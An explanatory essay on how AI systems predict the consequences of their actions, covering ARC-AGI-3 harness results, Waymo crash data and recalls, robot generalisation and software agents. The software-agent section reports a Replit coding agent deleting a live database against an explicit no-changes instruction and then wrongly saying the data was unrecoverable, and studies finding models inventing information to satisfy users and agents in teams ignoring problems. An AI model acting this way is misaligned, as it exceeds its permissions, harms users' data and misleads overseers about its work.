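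According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet answered by ruling out harnesses that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer can use. Since September, ARC Prize has reported results separately for two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing a long conversation.

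Comparing scores from different harnesses made the progress look larger than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model with the 99.9% score, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

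Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show how much depends on memory:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters in the Provider Adapter harness. In the standard harness, the model does much better when it reasons longer, perhaps because it has to reconstruct so much before each move. Oddly, it scores higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible replies, which the standard harness preserves.

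The last row also complicates the usual explanation that the adapter does better because it keeps the model's reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or none to keep, yet the adapter still adds more than 60 points. Much of its advantage must then come from how it stores the rest of the history.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to manage with it. This seems a little unfair to the models, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But the standard harness does measure something useful, because a model that takes its own notes must decide early which facts will matter later. The designers of the robot with the bomb on its wagon faced the same problem of relevance. Gemini 4 Argon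 is within about three points of GPT-6.2 Astra when the adapter manages its memory, but 20 points behind when it has to take its own notes. The two models therefore seem to differ more in choosing what to remember than in working out the games.

### Explicit rules that the network wrote

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called an OpenAI product's creation and manipulation of symbolic world models "*extraordinarily* vindicating" for his case for explicit symbols. Astra's notes do contain what he says pattern recognition lacks. For example, "14=1" gives a variable a value, and "extend8 to3" applies an operation to a variable. The comparison between harnesses also supports his case, because GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it had to express its theory as a program and test it.

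However, nobody gave Astra the rules of these games or the notation. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, its habit of writing such models came from training, as people who rely on training would have predicted. Schema falls in between, because its designers built in a procedure for finding rules but no rule of any game. Sutton objected that built-in knowledge stops helping as computation grows. This has some support here too, since models needed a harness to make them write explicit theories in July, but Astra was writing them unprompted by September.

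The result supports Marcus's view of what good reasoning about consequences looks like, but also his opponents' view of where it can come from. It doesn't prove that a network has to write its rules down, because Astra may do much of its reasoning in its latent states, and the Provider Adapter harness preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read.

It is also unclear what kind of training was responsible, because OpenAI has not explained how Astra differs from its predecessor. Marcus complained about this and said the key question was how robust the ability is. A company could generate practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, just as models seem to have practised on puzzles like those in earlier versions of the test. Such practice is less useful because the hidden games are deliberately unlike the published ones, but it could still teach a model to test each key, write down the effect and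 look for a target pattern.

Even so, the test was mainly meant to measure a general habit of this kind. Learning how to investigate an unfamiliar game is more useful to a model than learning the rules of any one game, provided the habit carries over to environments that are not games.

### Limits of the games

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It says that the test is narrow in scope and format, and that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

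In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result. One wrong prediction is therefore enough to refute a program, and one experiment can decide between two programs. Prediction errors also don't build up as they do for a robot, because a program with the right rules and the right starting state is still exactly right after 50 steps. If each action had its expected effect only nine times out of ten, a 20-step plan would go as predicted about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An agent would have to repeat its experiments to tell whether a prediction failed because of a wrong rule or by chance, and its best plan would allow for actions that fail.

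The games are simpler than a street in other ways. A model receives the exact colour of every cell, so it can't miscount half-hidden objects as it might in a photograph. Nothing moves while it thinks, whereas a car can travel 14 metres during one second of thought. Some games also let the player undo an action.

"Closed-ended" means that the designers of each game chose a definite way to win. The player has to discover the goal but knows that there is one, and the game moves to the next level when the player reaches it. Outside a game, people often have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and they may get no signal when they achieve it. The next version of the test may not test this either. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

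## Acting on predicted consequences on roads, in robots and in software

A wrong prediction in an ARC-AGI-3 game wastes a few moves, but on a road it can injure somebody, and other drivers don't wait while a computer works out what to do. Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, and US companies must report their crashes and safety defects to regulators, so the public data on cars is much better than on robots or software agents.

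### From sensors to a path

Most automated cars divide the work among separate programs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the sensors through perception, planning and control to the steering and brakes. Endsley's three levels of situation awareness only partly match these programs. The perception program covers the first level, perception. Comprehension, the second, lies somewhere between the perception and planning programs, and projection, the third, happens largely inside planning.

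The perception program combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It detects objects, tracks them and marks which parts of the road are free.

Comprehension is harder, because the risk of driving into free space depends on the situation. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the sensors detect much the same empty strip of road. In the first, traffic has backed up in the right-hand lane of a motorway and the lane beside it is clear, so a car can reasonably use that lane at normal speed. In the second, a school bus is waiting on the left, there is a school on the right and lessons have just ended, so a child may step out from between parked cars. The date matters too, since the street is less risky on a school holiday. Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at combining such facts.

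The program can't observe other road users' goals, so for projection it usually predicts several possible paths for each of them, with a probability for each path. Newer methods predict road users jointly, because whether one car goes often depends on whether another gives way. The planner then compares possible paths for its own car by considering how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is.

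A lane change shows why prediction and planning are hard to separate. Suppose a taxi needs to move left while another car is coming up in that lane. In recorded traffic, the approaching car keeps its speed nine times out of ten (an invented figure), mostly because nobody is moving in front of it. A planner that relies on this pattern will wait for a large gap, which may take a long time in heavy traffic.

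The program could instead predict what the other driver will do if the taxi moves over. In the recordings, drivers might make room 95% of the time when somebody moves over, which makes the move look safe. But people often move over only after the other driver has slowed to let them in, so the recordings exaggerate how many drivers would make room for a car that simply moved. The warning lights example involved the same confusion between seeing and doing. Ullrich and colleagues report that planners whose predictions depend on the car's own plan behave more aggressively than planners without this link. Researchers are trying to let prediction and planning influence each other.

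### The crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These counts follow from its published rates and percentages:

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
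| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| With any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Any injury, between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 |
| Any injury, front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 88 | 169 |
| Any injury, involving pedestrians | 7 | 93 |

Waymo compiled these figures itself, though from crash reports that the law requires and other researchers can check. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the comparison may understate its advantage there. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where some of the worst misjudgements have happened.

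The difference is too large to put down to chance, and it counts against the view that trained networks can't cope with open situations. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from good prediction, because a driverless car also never drinks or looks at a phone, and it has sensors on every side.

A crash rate is an average over all miles, so rare situations hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect a language model's average prediction error. A fleet could misjudge every stopped school bus without visibly changing its crash rate, as long as nobody was hit. Regulators' files are more useful for such cases.

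The mistakes in these files have different causes and need different remedies. Sometimes a system does not predict a consequence. Sometimes it predicts the danger, or at least detects signs of it, but gives it too little weight when choosing what to do. And a system that handles a situation correctly almost every time will still fail many times if the situation is common enough.

### Consequences that the car did not foresee

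On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. She had minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo said that she had run out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car should have driven more cautiously given the children, crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

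This is close to the example of the ball and the child. The regulator is asking what the car should have expected before the child was visible, whereas Waymo defends how quickly it reacted afterwards. The car probably needed to be going only slightly slower to avoid the crash. Braking equally hard over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here the reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9, so if Waymo's figures are right, a car travelling at just under 16 mph would have stopped in time with the same braking.

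Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones.

A case from November is more like a failure of comprehension. Police were slowing a highway with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a Waymo car tried to overtake the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Overtaking slow vehicles is usually sensible, and was wrong here only because of why they were slow. Waymo hasn't said which part of the software was at fault. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a recall that also covers intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. There too, the driver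 has to disregard what the road layout and lights normally mean.

### Dangers that counted for too little

The best-documented case is Waymo's handling of school buses. In most of the US, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for one. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

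NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus, but their software also has a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could calculate that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

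A change in prediction can have this effect even if nobody changes the planner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planner assigns a penalty of 4 to passing a stop arm and a penalty of 10 to holding up a priority vehicle, and multiplies the second penalty by the probability that the car is in the way. If the prediction program estimates that probability at 10%, the penalty is 1 for waiting and 4 for driving on, so the car waits. If a new version estimates it at 60%, the penalty for waiting rises to 6 and the car drives past the bus.

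The new predictions were therefore mistaken, and the software let a minor goal outweigh the rule about school buses. Waymo addressed the second problem by no longer ranking the avoidance of delay above staying still for the bus. This closely resembles the guardrail costs in LeCun's proposals and is the kind of rule Marcus recommends. The case also illustrates a warning from Ullrich and colleagues that testing each program separately, as engineers like to do, becomes less reliable as the programs depend more on one another. Here, a feature that had worked before began to fail because of a change somewhere else.

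In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing does not explain why the car slowed down instead of stopping. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so the planner may have weighed the two risks incorrectly. As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood, so in effect people now make part of the judgement before the car sets off.

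Some freeway incidents also seem to belong here. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. The recall filing attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to not recognising the construction zone, or to both. Waymo changed the software to improve recognition, give construction zones more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

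The fix did not last. According to Rivers, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated its software again on 6 November. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, saying its cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

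People who expect more training to be enough can say that each failure produces the data to correct it. This may be true in the long run, but a cone in an unexpected place can be a slightly different problem every time, and two rounds of corrections in five months did not solve it. Sceptics who claim that machines can't tell what matters, however, have to explain why these systems had 15 injury crashes at intersections when human drivers would have had about 400. The systems apparently recognise what matters well in common situations and much less well in uncommon ones.

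### When the car asks a person

A car can send a question to a remote worker when its software has low confidence in a decision. This is sensible for rare situations, but it can fail in its own ways.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and says they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The cars sometimes ask a person for confirmation before crossing. Because so many lights were out at once, these requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked streets that were already congested. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the designers had apparently not allowed for all the cars being unsure at the same time.

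On 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the car as the first vehicle to stop. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans.

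The car therefore behaved better than the people around it until a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. It had detected enough to stop and ask the right question. It is harder to say whether the software should have followed the answer over its own sensor data, since a remote worker is useful only if the car sometimes accepts a correction.

Austin's school district had counted 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the fix had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating the software. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If that is right, the later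 corrections may have worked better than the first one.

### Robots in places they have not trained in

Robots have no comparable record, and their success rates are far below what driving would require. In two unfamiliar laboratories, robots using V-JEPA 2 failed in one trial in five to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, even though people had divided the task into stages.

In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. The number of different homes in that data mattered a great deal. With about 100 of them, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. Varied training helped the taxi networks in much the same way. This is some evidence that ordinary training can produce general skills, at least for tidying rooms.

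Smaller changes can still make a robot fail. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanoid Factors* that many current methods for handling objects often fail when the camera's viewpoint differs from the one in training. This matters especially for a robot with a movable head, because its viewpoint changes whenever it looks around. If the network misjudges where a cup is because the camera has moved, it will predict the results of its actions from the wrong starting point.

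Success rates for single actions also make robots sound more capable than they are. A robot that moves a cup successfully 80% of the time will clear a table of ten cups without a failure only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). But a failed grasp is often harmless. If the robot notices each failure and can try up to three times per cup, its chance of moving one cup rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) and its chance of clearing the table to about 92%. This assumes that no cup breaks and that whatever caused the first failure doesn't make later attempts less likely to succeed.

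### Software agents

Consequences should be easier to check in software, because an agent can often try an action on a copy first. Agents don't always do this. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. Afterwards the agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it.

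The agent was wrong about the effects of its actions at least once, when it said the data was lost. When it ran the command that emptied the live database, it may not have predicted that result, or it may have predicted it and given Lemkin's instruction too little weight. We can't tell which from the agent's later explanation, because a language model's account of why it acted is not a reliable record of what caused the action. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that the same mistake would do less damage whatever its cause.

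Agents that predict the results of an action before taking it have had some success. The developers of WebDreamer, described earlier, tested it on shopping sites and similar websites. Yu Gu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that it completed about 24% of the tasks, compared with about 18% for the same language model without the predictions. An agent that tried different actions on the sites and then went back did slightly better, at about 26%. But an agent can't go back after it has sent a message or paid for something, so WebDreamer's slightly lower completion rate may be an acceptable trade-off. The later test with tutorials showed that such gains are not guaranteed.

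Acting too early is a common problem. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested language models as voice assistants in a simulated car, with 58 tools for tasks such as navigation and charging. Some requests were ambiguous, and the assistant had to ask the user or look up the missing information before acting. Even the leading reasoning models of January 2026 succeeded consistently on fewer than half of these requests, mainly because they acted before working out what the user wanted. Models often succeeded on some attempts at a task but failed on others. They also frequently made something up to satisfy the user when a tool or piece of information was missing.

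A model doing office work may miss what matters, for example by leaving the main finding out of a report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an experiment shows directly whether an idea is right, but research results alone don't show which finding a reader will care about.

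Agents can also notice a problem and do nothing about it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Much of the gap in safety came from this diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also find among people in groups. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents discuss the work or criticise one another did not reliably help. The successful remedies added no new ability to predict, so the agents were probably already capable of behaving better. Waymo's school-bus remedy also changed what took priority without adding predictive ability.

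### Right almost every time

Many of these systems are right most of the time but may still often fail at long tasks. As in long written reasoning, if one mistake ruins the result, a task of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds only about 37% of the time. A 90% chance of success would require each step to be about 99.9% reliable.

It is usually easier to catch mistakes than to make ten times fewer of them. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the mistakes, never rejects correct work, and makes the agent repeat the step until the check passes. The chance that a step still ends up wrong is

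0.01 × (1 − c) / (1 − 0.01 × c).

Over 100 steps, this gives:

| Checking | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches half the mistakes | 60% |
| Catches nine in ten | 90% |
| Catches nine in ten, but ten of the steps cannot be undone | 83% |

In the last row, the check comes after the action, which is too late for steps such as deleting data, sending money or driving past a school bus. To catch a mistake in one of those steps, the agent has to predict the result before it acts. If its predictions catch nine in ten of those mistakes too, the chance of success returns to 90%. Predicting consequences therefore helps an agent most at a small number of steps, where it can work slowly and carefully. Engineers can also reduce the number of such steps, as Replit did by separating its databases.

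The calculation assumes that the check fails independently of the step, which is often untrue. A model that miscounted the keys in a photograph may well miscount them again when it checks. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so they are likely to approve some of their own mistakes. If an agent can't detect half of its mistakes, rechecking its own work can't raise its chance of success above 60%. An independent check, such as a program that runs the code or a sensor that measures whether the cup has moved, avoids this problem. Independent checks can also fail, as in Austin, where the person doing the checking was wrong.

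False alarms also cause problems. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of a software agent's correct steps, the agent repeats them unnecessarily, which does little harm. In a fleet of cars that refers uncertain cases to a few remote workers, the same rate could stop traffic, as happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco during a power outage.
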